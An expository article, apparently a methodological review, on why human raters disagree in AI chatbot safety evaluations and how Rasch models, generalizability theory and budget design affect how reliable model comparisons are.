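Every ICC(2,1) is below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in the guidelines the team chose. Averaging the three raters' scores raised the figures only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Some of the low reliability may come from the material, because the harm scores are near the safe end of the scale. The responses therefore probably differed little in harmfulness, which by itself lowers reliability.

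The team also measured how far the scores for a response typically lay from their mean. This deviation was largest where a response risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points), followed by suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues stress that experts disagreed most where the stakes were highest. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). By comparison, raters A and C differed by 1.69 points in their average scores for boundaries.

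The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided harm. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, so a safe but cold answer could fail. Rater C looked for attention to cultural context and applied the strictest standards, giving 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 for boundaries. The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects three coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error.

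The scores don't fit these descriptions of the raters as neatly as the paper suggests. The printed rubric defines a 5 for severity as "no foreseeable harm", so rater C's high harm scores would mean that C found the responses the least dangerous of the three, and that rater B, not the safety-first rater A, found them the most dangerous. The paper instead takes C's scores as a sign that C found the responses more dangerous than the others did, which would match C's low scores for empathy and boundaries. If C did use the harm scales the other way round, that would be a plain error, which calibration ought to catch.

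### Does a negative alpha mean opposite opinions?

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. In the earlier example, two raters put four responses in the same order but had an alpha of −0.4 because one of them scored every response two points higher. A negative alpha is therefore not enough to infer, as Jafari and colleagues do, that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low.

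The study's own ICC is evidence against the inference. The numerator of ICC(2,1), the variance between items, is in practice the average covariance between pairs of raters, so it would be negative if the psychiatrists' scores had mostly moved in opposite directions. For boundaries the ICC was 0.087, with an interval of 0.051 to 0.123, so on average their scores moved weakly in the same direction.

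Differences in severity are enough to explain the negative alpha. When three raters score every response, interval alpha falls below zero if the variance between the raters' averages is more than three times the variance between the responses. The raters' averages for boundaries (3.82, 3.54 and 2.13) have a variance of 0.82, so alpha would stay above zero only if the variance between the responses were more than about 0.27. Given an ICC of 0.087 and the way raters A and C used the scale, that variance is very unlikely to have been more than 0.22. The threshold is approximate because it assumes interval alpha, and the team describes its alpha as suited to ordinal data.

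Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 92% of all responses and to 96% (163 of 170) of those that rater A gave a 4, so C's score barely depended on A's. The paper presents the 96% figure as evidence of fundamentally different standards, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. C did score much lower than A, but C's scores contain very little information about which responses handled boundaries better.

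### Would more calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that the disagreement is error. They note that agreement was poor despite a calibration session, and that the interviews revealed differences of principle rather than confusion about the rubric. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and the paper's authors likewise argue that discussing disputed cases assumes there is a correct answer to find.

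The wording of the boundaries scale suggests that calibration could have resolved more of the disagreement. A response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. Whether a response states its role is largely a matter of fact. If one psychiatrist found such a statement and another found no disclaimer in the same text, they were probably counting different things as disclaimers, and a second calibration session could have settled what counts. It could not have settled how much an AI should disclaim, which, according to the interviews, is what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

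The study's design also makes it hard to attribute the scores to the raters' philosophies. The researchers chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty and outlook, with only one for each outlook, so a "safety-first" effect can't be distinguished from rater A's personal habits. Separating the two would take several raters of each outlook, with closer agreement within the groups than between them. The interviews also came after the ratings, and the interview guide included a question about why the ratings differed, which could prompt a principled explanation even for a careless score.

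Missing context may also have caused the disagreement. Clinicians normally know a patient's history and can see how the person looks and behaves, but these raters had only a short text. Two raters with the same standards could give different scores if one pictured a user in immediate danger and the other pictured a user venting after a bad day.

Jafari and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how far their finding extends. They write in their limitations section that better calibration might address some of the differences, but in their conclusion that it could not resolve them. They call their result an existence proof, and it does show that three trained experts can fail to agree after a 90-minute session. However, three people and one session are too few to show that no training would have worked.

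Agreement between clinicians varies in other studies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated individual chatbot replies for concerning behaviour, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.31. The clinicians who rated suicide-risk conversations for Bentley and colleagues agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.77. Their form asked about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The team checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters feedback. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so they may have shared more assumptions than psychiatrists chosen for their differences.

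This is good evidence that clinicians can agree about suicide risk when they have a detailed form and continuing feedback. But as a defender of the psychiatrist study could point out, the form already set the standard, and the clinicians only agreed on whether chatbots met it. The same is true of most successful calibration, though publishing the standard at least lets outsiders object to it.

The split votes in the suicide-risk study look more like individual error or personal severity than a clash between professions. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. The psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one votes, when chance alone would have produced about 38. In the other 106, one counsellor or therapist disagreed with the other two raters. If the counsellors and therapists had shared a standard that the psychologists rejected, they would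 have outvoted the psychologist often.

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the psychiatrist study's team later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, whose ratings were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the three psychiatrists in the original study were unusual, but it can't show why people disagreed, since random answers would also produce an even split.

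### Separating the rater from the response

Psychometricians have a standard tool for estimating rater severity, the many-facet Rasch model. It treats each score as the joint result of several "facets", including the thing rated, the question asked and the person answering. For a harm scale it can take this form:

ln(Pk / Pk−1) = θ − δ + c − τk

Pk is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pk−1 is the probability of the next score down. On the right, θ is the harmfulness of the item, c is the severity of the rater, and δ is the difficulty of the question. For example, an item must be more harmful to score high on a question about inciting violence than on one about rudeness. The threshold τk is the extra harmfulness needed to move from k − 1 to k. These four terms are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds.

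Published versions of the model usually subtract the rater's term. This suits educational testing, where the model is common and a severe examiner gives low marks. On a harm scale, however, subtracting the term would make the rater who finds the least harm the "most severe". The model above adds the term instead, so that "severe" has its ordinary meaning of quick to see harm.

Suppose an answer has a harmfulness of 1.0, the threshold between a 2 and a 3 is 0.5, and δ is 0. For a rater of average severity (c = 0), the log-odds of giving a 3 rather than a 2 are 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. For a rater with c = 1, the log-odds are 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. Each additional logit of severity multiplies the odds by 2.7 on every item and at every step of the scale.

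The model uses overlapping ratings to separate raters' severity from items' harmfulness. When two raters score the same item on the same question, θ, δ and τ cancel, and the difference between their log-odds is the difference in their severity. When one rater scores two items, severity cancels and the difference in harmfulness remains. Software fits all these comparisons at once, so each rater doesn't have to score everything. Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that the design must still link the raters through common items, and that the adjustments are only as good as the model's fit to the data.

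If rater 1 scores only model A and rater 2 scores only model B, the method cannot separate the raters' severity from the models' harmfulness. Adding one logit to rater 1's severity and subtracting one from the harmfulness of every response from A leaves each predicted score unchanged, so A's scores could come from a safe model rated harshly or a harmful model rated leniently.

Analysts have to fix a zero point for severity, often by setting the panel's average to zero. A panel in which everyone overlooks the same danger would then appear neutral. The estimates also don't show why a rater is severe, because a rater who misread the scale's anchors and one with a considered ethical position could get the same severity estimate, c.

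The standard many-facet Rasch model also makes strong assumptions about raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) points out that it treats all raters as equally consistent and each rater as equally severe towards everything they score. The paper's extension adds a term for a rater's bias towards each subject (here, each response) and measures the rater's inconsistency by the spread of those biases. This requires several questions per response, because with a single score, a rater's bias towards that response can't be distinguished from a momentary slip.

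Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the Rasch model to adjust human ratings of machine-written summaries for severity. They also discuss centrality, a rater's habit of staying near the middle of the scale. A severity adjustment would help little with a rater like psychiatrist C on boundaries, because it could move all those 2s up or down together but could not recover distinctions that C did not record.

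The psychiatrists' averages also show that, on the printed rubric, C was the strictest rater for empathy and boundaries but the most lenient for harm. A single severity value per rater, fitted across all eight factors, would average these differences together and describe C's ratings poorly.

### The same conversations, 104 raters

Most safety studies have too few raters to distinguish one person's habits from a wider pattern. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had provoked it into misbehaving. In DICES-350, the smaller of the two collections, 123 raters from the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Each rater answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 safety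 questions, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 raters and 36,400 overall verdicts. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Evaluators have to decide what counts as error early, when they choose whose ratings to remove. The grounds for removal here included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Speed is a reasonable sign of inattention, but a uniform label is harder to interpret because someone could sincerely think all of these replies were acceptable. A slightly looser version of the same-label rule would have removed psychiatrist C's boundaries scores, which the Stanford-led team treats as a principled position.

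The filter also changed the make-up of the panel. It removed 14 of 61 men (23%) and 5 of 62 women (8%), based on the published counts before and after filtering. By race, it removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters, 5 of 26 Asian raters, 3 of 16 multiracial raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. The numbers are small, and the men may simply have been less careful, but a rule intended to remove noise can change whose standards the average reflects.

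Trust and safety experts, who write Google's rating guidelines, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random errors in applying a shared standard would not normally be so one-sided. The experts apparently had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe, or recognised policy violations that the crowd missed, so averaging more crowd ratings would not remove the disagreement.

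Differences between demographic groups are harder to establish. Aroyo and colleagues report that some characteristics affect judgements of safety more than others. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a chance-corrected coefficient, but White raters agreed most when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. These results concern agreement within groups. They do not show which group is more severe, because a group can rate harshly whether or not its members agree.

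Comparisons of severity between groups in DICES-350 are limited by the number of raters, not by the number of verdicts (36,400). The dataset kept 23 Black and 25 White raters. With groups this small, the gap in average severity would have to exceed about 0.57 times the standard deviation between individual raters to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Treating every verdict as independent would make much smaller gaps appear significant.

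Niu and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to a small part of these data, the ratings of 100 conversations by five randomly chosen raters. The raters' severity, meaning how readily they reported harm, spanned 2.49 logits. On the same conversation and question, the most severe rater's odds of choosing a category over the one below it ("unsure" over "no", say) were about 12 times the least severe rater's. Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time.

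Each rater nonetheless seemed self-consistent. Infit compares the actual irregularity of a rater's scores with the amount the model predicts, and a value of 1 means the two match. The raters' values were between 0.89 and 1.16. This pattern favours stable personal thresholds over carelessness, but there are reasons for caution. The rater who found the least harm gave scores near zero throughout, and a careless rater could produce similarly consistent scores by clicking "no" every time. One of the six questions in the analysis was the overall verdict, which follows mechanically from the other answers and can make raters look more regular than they are. The residuals also suggested that the questions measured several different things, which a single severity value cannot capture.

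### When the severity depends on the item

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put human and machine raters on one scale, using social media comments rather than chatbot output. For the human ratings, 11,143 people had scored 50,070 comments on ten questions ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values from these ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

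All nine models had a lower threshold for flagging a comment as hateful than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52).

A single severity value for each model left out differences between questions and between target groups. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, the models were more likely than their overall severity predicted to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also depended on whom a comment targeted, and the shift was statistically significant for 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. Every model had a lower threshold for comments aimed at Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments aimed at gay people.

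These patterns in the models' ratings are too regular to be random error, but that alone is no reason for an evaluator to preserve them. The same is true of human ratings. A systematic disagreement between people isn't noise, but it may still come from prejudice or a misreading of the scale. Statistics cannot settle whether a standard deserves weight, so that has to be argued separately.

### Average, clarify or preserve?

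People who train and test models usually treat disagreement as noise around one right score and average it away. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, whose CrowdTruth framework Jafari and colleagues describe, argue instead that raters often disagree because an item really is ambiguous, and that a single label discards this information. The psychiatrist study goes further, defending the position that even a perfectly clear response can divide competent people because they want different things from it, and that the evaluator should keep their views separate. DICES takes a similar approach, and its creators deliberately write of "diversity" rather than "bias".

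Aroyo and colleagues also concede that they cannot yet fully distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error, badly designed tasks and poor items. The most useful missing evidence is repeat ratings by the same person. Suppose three raters score four answers for harm and score them again a month later, having forgotten their first scores:

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
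| P | 2, then 4 | 4, then 2 | 3, then 3 |
| Q | 2, then 2 | 4, then 4 | 3, then 3 |
| R | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 | 2, then 2 |
| S | 4, then 4 | 2, then 2 | 3, then 3 |

P and Q have identical scores in the first round. The second round shows that the disagreement over P was noise, because raters 1 and 2 swapped places, while the disagreement over Q was stable. On R the raters fall in the same order as on Q, which suggests that rater 2 is generally more severe than rater 1. On S the order is reversed in both rounds, so something about that answer troubles rater 1 in particular. An interview could help find out what, and rater 1's explanation would be more convincing if it also predicted their scores on new answers.

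When an item is ambiguous, many raters split over it while agreeing about similar items, and the split narrows when the evaluator supplies a missing fact, such as the user's age or whether the user is in immediate danger. In the psychiatrist study and DICES-350, each person rated each item once, so we can't tell from either how much of the disagreement would have remained if the same people had rated the items again.

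If raters disagree because of random error, averaging their ratings is right, and more ratings make the average more accurate. If some raters are consistently harsher than others, the difference cancels out in comparisons between models when the same people rate every model, so it matters mainly for absolute claims about harm. If raters disagree because an item is ambiguous, it is better to rewrite the prompt or add context, since an average of 3 from raters who gave 1s and 5s reflects neither reading of the item.

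When raters disagree because their standards differ, averaging their scores is a decision about whose view counts. Jafari and colleagues call it a policy choice that determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. Stanford HAI quotes Jafari as saying, "Preserve the disagreement. Don't average it away." The team proposes publishing the distribution of expert scores, modelling each clinical outlook separately and disclosing which outlooks shaped a system.

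That advice has drawbacks. Preserving every disagreement also preserves slips and misread scales, and a developer must still choose what the chatbot will say to a suicidal user. Jafari also says that averaging fails to reach the ground truth whether 3, 10 or 1,000 experts take part. This is correct if "ground truth" means an answer that all the experts would accept. A large, well-chosen sample can still estimate the average view of a profession or a public, and a developer could reasonably decide to follow that view. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists selected for their differences does not provide such an estimate.

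The objection to averaging is stronger for training than for comparing models. A model trained on averaged scores may learn behaviour that none of the experts would endorse. A comparison only needs the experts to agree on which model is safer, so it doesn't matter if some are consistently stricter than others. But if they disagree about which model is safer, averaging can hide the disagreement. Suppose a strict rater gives model A an average harm score of 2.0 and model B 2.5, while a lenient rater gives A 1.7 and B 1.2. Both models then average 1.85 and appear equally safe, although each rater sees a clear difference. Evaluators can show this by publishing the difference between the models for each rater, which requires no further ratings.

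## How many raters and items does a trustworthy comparison need?

Publishing the difference between each rater's scores for two models shows whether those raters agree about which is safer, but not whether three other raters, or 50 other prompts, would have led to the same conclusion. To address that question, researchers can use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They split the variance of the scores by source, then estimate how much variance from each source would remain with a different number of raters or prompts.

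### Splitting the variance

In the invented comparison of models A and B, three raters scored both models' answers to the same 50 prompts. The 300 scores can differ for seven reasons. The variances below are also invented, but they match the earlier figures where those exist: a gap of 0.4 points between the models, a standard deviation of 0.5 for rater severity and a standard deviation of 0.8 for noise.

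| Source | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | B is more harmful than A on average | 0.08 |
| Prompt | Some prompts draw harm out of both models | 0.50 |
| Model × prompt | A fails on some prompts, B on others | 0.42 |
| Rater | One rater is harsher about everything | 0.25 |
| Model × rater | One rater dislikes A's chatty style | 0.03 |
| Prompt × rater | One rater is strict about drugs | 0.08 |
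| Everything else | A slip, or a reaction to one particular answer | 0.64 |

The variances add up to 2.00, so the difference between the models makes up 4% of the total. Researchers estimate these components in a generalizability study, or G-study, usually by analysis of variance. For example, if the raters' averages differ by more than noise alone would produce, the excess is an estimate of the variance in severity. Without repeat ratings, the last row combines slips with real reactions to an answer, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains.

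A decision study, or D-study, then predicts the reliability of a planned evaluation. It divides the error variance from each source by the number of prompts, raters or both that the evaluator will average over.

### One response or two models?

If the evaluator wants a dependable score for a single response, all real differences between responses count as signal, whether they come from the model, the prompt or the combination of the two. These add up to 1.00. The four rows that involve a rater count as error and also add up to 1.00. One rater's score has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. These are the ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) described earlier.

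For ranking the models, only the 0.08 is signal. With n_p prompts and n_r raters, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = Var(model) / (Var(model) + Var(model × prompt)/n_p + Var(model × rater)/n_r + Var(everything else)/(n_p × n_r))

With 50 prompts and three raters, that is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.0084 + 0.0100 + 0.0043), or 0.78. Prompt difficulty and rater severity are not in the denominator because the same raters scored both models on the same prompts.

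The coefficients for one response and for the ranking are close here, but they can differ widely. If the models were 0.1 points apart instead of 0.4, the model variance would shrink to 0.005. The three-rater reliability for a single response would barely change, from 0.75 to 0.74, but G, the coefficient for the ranking, would fall to 0.18. Good agreement on individual responses therefore doesn't show that a ranking of models would replicate. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 annotations of machine translations to find out which study designs rank systems the same way when someone repeats the evaluation.

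The model × rater variance of 0.03 is the smallest in the table, but it produces the largest error term in the formula because the evaluator divides it by only three raters, while dividing the model × prompt variance of 0.42 by 50 prompts. Adding prompts would not reduce the rater term, so with three raters G could not exceed 0.89, however many prompts the evaluator used.

Two models are too few to estimate the variance between models precisely, so for a single pair the standard error of the difference is more useful. Here it is √(2 × 0.0227), or 0.21 points. The earlier figure of 0.09 applies only if the 50 prompts are the only ones of interest and each rater is equally harsh on both models. The gap of 0.4 points is about 1.9 times the larger standard error, which is not convincing evidence that A is safer when there are only three raters.

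A claim about one model's level of harm must account for more sources of error than a comparison between models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things rated, from absolute error, which also includes anything that moves all the scores up or down. In the example, absolute error also includes rater severity, prompt difficulty and their interaction. With these included, the standard error of A's average is 0.34 points, so its average of 1.8 is weak evidence that its true average is below 2.

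In all of these figures, the raters are a sample, which the theory calls a random facet. An evaluator who cares only about these three people's judgments can treat them as fixed. Their differing opinions of the two models then count as signal, and G rises from 0.78 to 0.88 with no new ratings. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on the theory's use in psychophysiology, notes that reliability is always relative to the set of conditions to which the researcher wants to generalize. A company might reasonably fix the raters if its own three-person policy team has the final say. But if it publishes the result as a fact about the models' safety, readers will assume that other competent raters would have found the same.

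### How many psychiatrists would it take?

When the only thing that changes is the number of raters per response, the D-study reduces to a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

ICC(1) is the reliability of a single rater, and ICC(k) is the reliability of the average of k raters. The same formula, applied in reverse, converted CASTLE's 0.87 to a single-rater figure.

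Across all eight of their factors, Jafari and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.269 for their three psychiatrists. Averaging the three gives (3 × 0.269)/(1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525. To find the number of raters for a target reliability R, the formula becomes:

k = R × (1 − ICC(1)) / (ICC(1) × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.8, this gives 10.9, so the team would need 11 psychiatrists. For boundaries, where the ICC was 0.087, it would need 42. The estimate of 42 is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the ICC (0.051 to 0.123) corresponds to a range of 29 to 75 psychiatrists.

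Eleven psychiatrists are also too few for the scores that matter most for safety. Analyzed separately, severity of harm would need 18 and likelihood of harm would need 21. The pooled ICC includes differences between factors, such as generally high harm scores and low boundaries scores, which can make responses look easier to tell apart than they are.

The projection fails when the raters are not a sample from the population whose view the evaluator wants. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity ratings, states the assumption that the raters are a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists because they differed from one another, so it is unclear what sort of person a fourth rater should be.

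Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a certain kind of response a 2 for boundaries and the other half a 4, so the profession's average is 3. If a hospital recruits a large panel and nine in ten of its members hold the strict view, the panel's average will be near 2.2. A second panel from the same hospital would average about the same, so the reliability could be excellent even though the score is 0.8 points below the profession's average. The formula has no term for this error, and more raters from the same hospital would not reduce it.

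A panel size projected from one set of models may also not suit another, so it is only a starting estimate. In the psychiatrist study, boundaries scores deviated from their mean by an average of 0.921 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.758 points for Grok-4's.

### Eight models, 290 sentences and three annotators

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports a full decision study on real ratings, though not of safety. Eight language models summarized the emotion in each of 290 Bangla sentences with one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every result from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores with none missing.

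A conventional analysis, which averages scores across annotators and tests the differences over sentences, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample, no pair differed significantly. The model accounted for 0.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 22.1% for the annotators' general severity and 18.8% for the sentences.

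The ranking was unstable because the annotators disagreed about the models. Differences in severity alone would have cancelled out, as in any within-subject comparison. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another's scores did not rise with the number of emojis. The best and worst models differed by only 0.34 points, so a preference for longer strings of emojis could decide the ranking. Removing one annotator changed the winner in two of the three possible cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of annotators and last with another.

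The study's G was 0.336. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that, with the same 290 sentences, a G of 0.8 would take 27 annotators and 0.9 would take 70. Adding sentences would barely help, since by the same formula an infinite number would raise G only to about 0.35 with three annotators.

Even 27 is probably optimistic. Using the observed variance of the eight models' average scores as the signal reproduces the published coefficients. But those averages differ partly because of the annotators' quirks, so this counts some of the error as signal. The standard method subtracts the error first, and here the result is negative, because the averages differ by less than we would expect from the annotators' disagreements alone. Researchers normally report a negative variance as zero, as in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). That would make G zero, and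 no number of annotators would raise it. Twenty-seven annotators would therefore be enough if the observed differences between the models were all real. Three are too few to show either that the models differ or that they are equally good.

Many safety studies have the same design, with a few experts, a few models and hundreds of prompts, and researchers could run the same check on their existing ratings.

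### More items or more ratings per item?

Evaluators often pay by the rating, so with a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have simulated this trade-off in a series of papers. In their simulations, two models label the same items as a human panel, and the better model is the one whose labels are closer to the panel's. One might compare two automated judges this way, but the best split of the budget may differ when people rate the answers of two chatbots.

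In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a model A that responds just as the human raters do and a model B that is a corrupted copy of A. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a significance test could tell the two apart. Even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, required at least 25 ratings per item.

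The number of ratings needed, and the best way to divide them among items, depend on the metric. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated categorical labels based on several datasets, including DICES-350, the chatbot conversations with over 100 raters each. For accuracy, which compares only the most common label for each conversation, the smallest sufficient number of ratings was 1,000, and the best design of that size had one rating per conversation. For total variation, which compares the whole spread of labels, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 per conversation.

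A majority vote hides noise. If B picks a random label 30% of the time, its most common label over 80 attempts will usually still match A's, so with many ratings B looks as accurate as A. The spread of B's labels still reveals the corruption, and more ratings make it easier to see. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are split between items and raters in a way that suits the metric.

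Those simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In DICES-350 the same people rated every conversation, so a harsh rater shifts all of the results. Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled whole raters, with all their ratings, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). For mean absolute error on DICES, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100. The smallest sufficient budget stayed at 1,000 ratings, though the result was closer to the significance threshold.

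When the comparison was made harder, with B's responses 20% corrupted instead of 30%, the best number rose only from 80 to 100, but the budget rose from 1,000 ratings to 2,500. Accuracy did not reach significance even with 50,000 ratings, the most the researchers tried. The advice that 1,000 ratings can be enough therefore depends on a fairly large difference between the models and, for DICES, on a favourable metric. The budget also depends on how raters share the work. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same raters had handled each batch of 20 comments, and accounting for this raised the budget for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500.

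The May simulations used at most 100 ratings per conversation, so the true optimum could be higher. At 100 per conversation, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. Ten are enough in the simulation because B's errors are scattered at random, so almost any ten conversations contain some. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of prompt. If a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of prompts, a random sample of ten will miss the problem 82% of the time, however many people rate each answer. This is a strong reason for safety evaluators not to copy the figure of 100 ratings per conversation.

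A Rasch analysis of the DICES-350 ratings, presented in October 2025, simulated panels of three to ten people drawn from the dataset's raters. Mean reliability rose from 62.2% with three people to 65.8% with six, 69.0% with eight and 70.3% with ten. The analysis therefore recommends diverse panels of at least eight to ten people.

The percentages do not rise with panel size as the reliability of an average would. If three raters had a reliability of 0.622, Spearman-Brown would predict 0.85 for ten, well above the simulation's 0.703. The percentages may be closer to a rate of agreement, in which case 70% is not comparable with the 0.70 reliability in psychometric textbooks. The effects of diversity and size are also hard to separate, since larger panels were generally more diverse. The best eight-person panel scored 70.1%, only about one point above the average for its size, whereas going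 from three people to ten added eight points. The simulation is reasonable evidence that three raters are too few for this material, but weak evidence for any particular larger number.

### Spending a fixed budget

The number of ratings per item and the number of raters in the whole study are separate choices, and the second is easy to overlook. Suppose an evaluator can afford 600 ratings to compare A with B. Using the invented variances from the table above, and always having the same rater score both models' answers to a prompt, four possible designs give these results:

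| Design | Different prompts | G | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, all scoring the same prompts | 100 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 5 raters, all scoring the same prompts | 60 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 30 raters, all scoring the same prompts | 10 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 30 raters, each scoring 10 different prompts | 300 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The last design is far better than the others at the same number of ratings. It averages across 300 prompts and 30 raters, and differences in rater severity still cancel out because each rater sees both models. Its drawback is that no two people rate the same answer, so the evaluator cannot measure agreement or spot a rater who has misread the scale. Having every rater also score a small common set of prompts solves this with a modest number of extra ratings.

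Thirty raters may be realistic for crowd work but not for psychiatry. If only three experts are available, giving each of them 100 different prompts reduces the standard error from 0.18 to 0.16, and more prompts after that help very little. Any remaining money would be better spent on a fourth expert.

These results depend on the variances, which an evaluator can estimate from a pilot in which everyone rates everything. The pilot should favour more raters over more prompts, because the model × rater variance often determines the design, and with two models and three raters its estimate has only two degrees of freedom. Ten raters scoring both models on 20 prompts would give nine degrees of freedom from 400 ratings.

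Other goals need different designs. To describe the range of opinion about a few contentious answers, an evaluator needs dozens of raters per answer, as in the DICES simulations. To find rare failures, an evaluator does better to cover as many prompts as possible and send suspicious answers to more raters. For a dependable verdict on one response, improving the rubric may be cheaper than adding raters. If clearer anchors raised a single rater's ICC from 0.269 to 0.50, a reliability of 0.8 would take four raters instead of 11.

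Automated ratings can also help evaluators decide which responses people should rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which a language model rates every response and people rate only a subsample. The human ratings go mainly to the types of evaluation where the automated ratings predict them poorly. To identify those types, an evaluator would first need enough human ratings of each type.

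## Does the choice of rating scale change the result?

Which model looks safer can depend on how many points the rating scale has and whether raters score each response or pick the better of two. Adding raters and prompts makes an average score more precise, but the average still depends on how the scale turns judgements into numbers.

### What an average assumes

The categories of a Likert-type scale have an order, so "very harmful" is worse than "moderately harmful". Averaging the ratings also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is the same amount of harm as the step from 1 to 2, and that one rater's 3 is equal to another's. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), a critique of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, criticizes papers for usually not mentioning the assumption of equal steps.

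Suppose raters score 100 answers each from two new models, C and D:

| Model | "Not at all harmful" (1) | "Moderately harmful" (3) | "Very harmful" (4) | Mean | Mean if "very" counts as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| D | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If the steps between labels are equal, D looks safer than C. If the step from "moderately" to "very" is three times as large as the others, "very" counts as 6 and C looks safer. The same ratings make C look safer whenever "very" counts as more than 5.

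Evaluators can check for this problem by comparing the share of each model's answers at or above each point on the scale. D has a smaller share than C at 2 or above (20% against 40%) but a larger share at 4 or above (20% against none). If one model had the larger share at every cut-off, it would have the higher mean however evaluators spaced the categories. When each model has the larger share at some cut-offs, as here, the ranking depends on how many moderately harmful answers are as bad as one very harmful answer.

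### Ordinal models

The usual statistical remedy is an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the categories. A common version, the cumulative link model, assumes that a rater senses a continuous amount of harm and gives a score above k when that amount passes a threshold:

ln(P(score > k) / P(score ≤ k)) = η − τk

Here η is the level of harm, which combines effects for the model, the prompt and the rater, and τk is the threshold. Software estimates the thresholds from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced. The Rasch model described earlier also estimates thresholds, but between neighbouring scores. If η is 0.7 higher for one model than for another, the first model's answers have about twice the odds of passing any given threshold.

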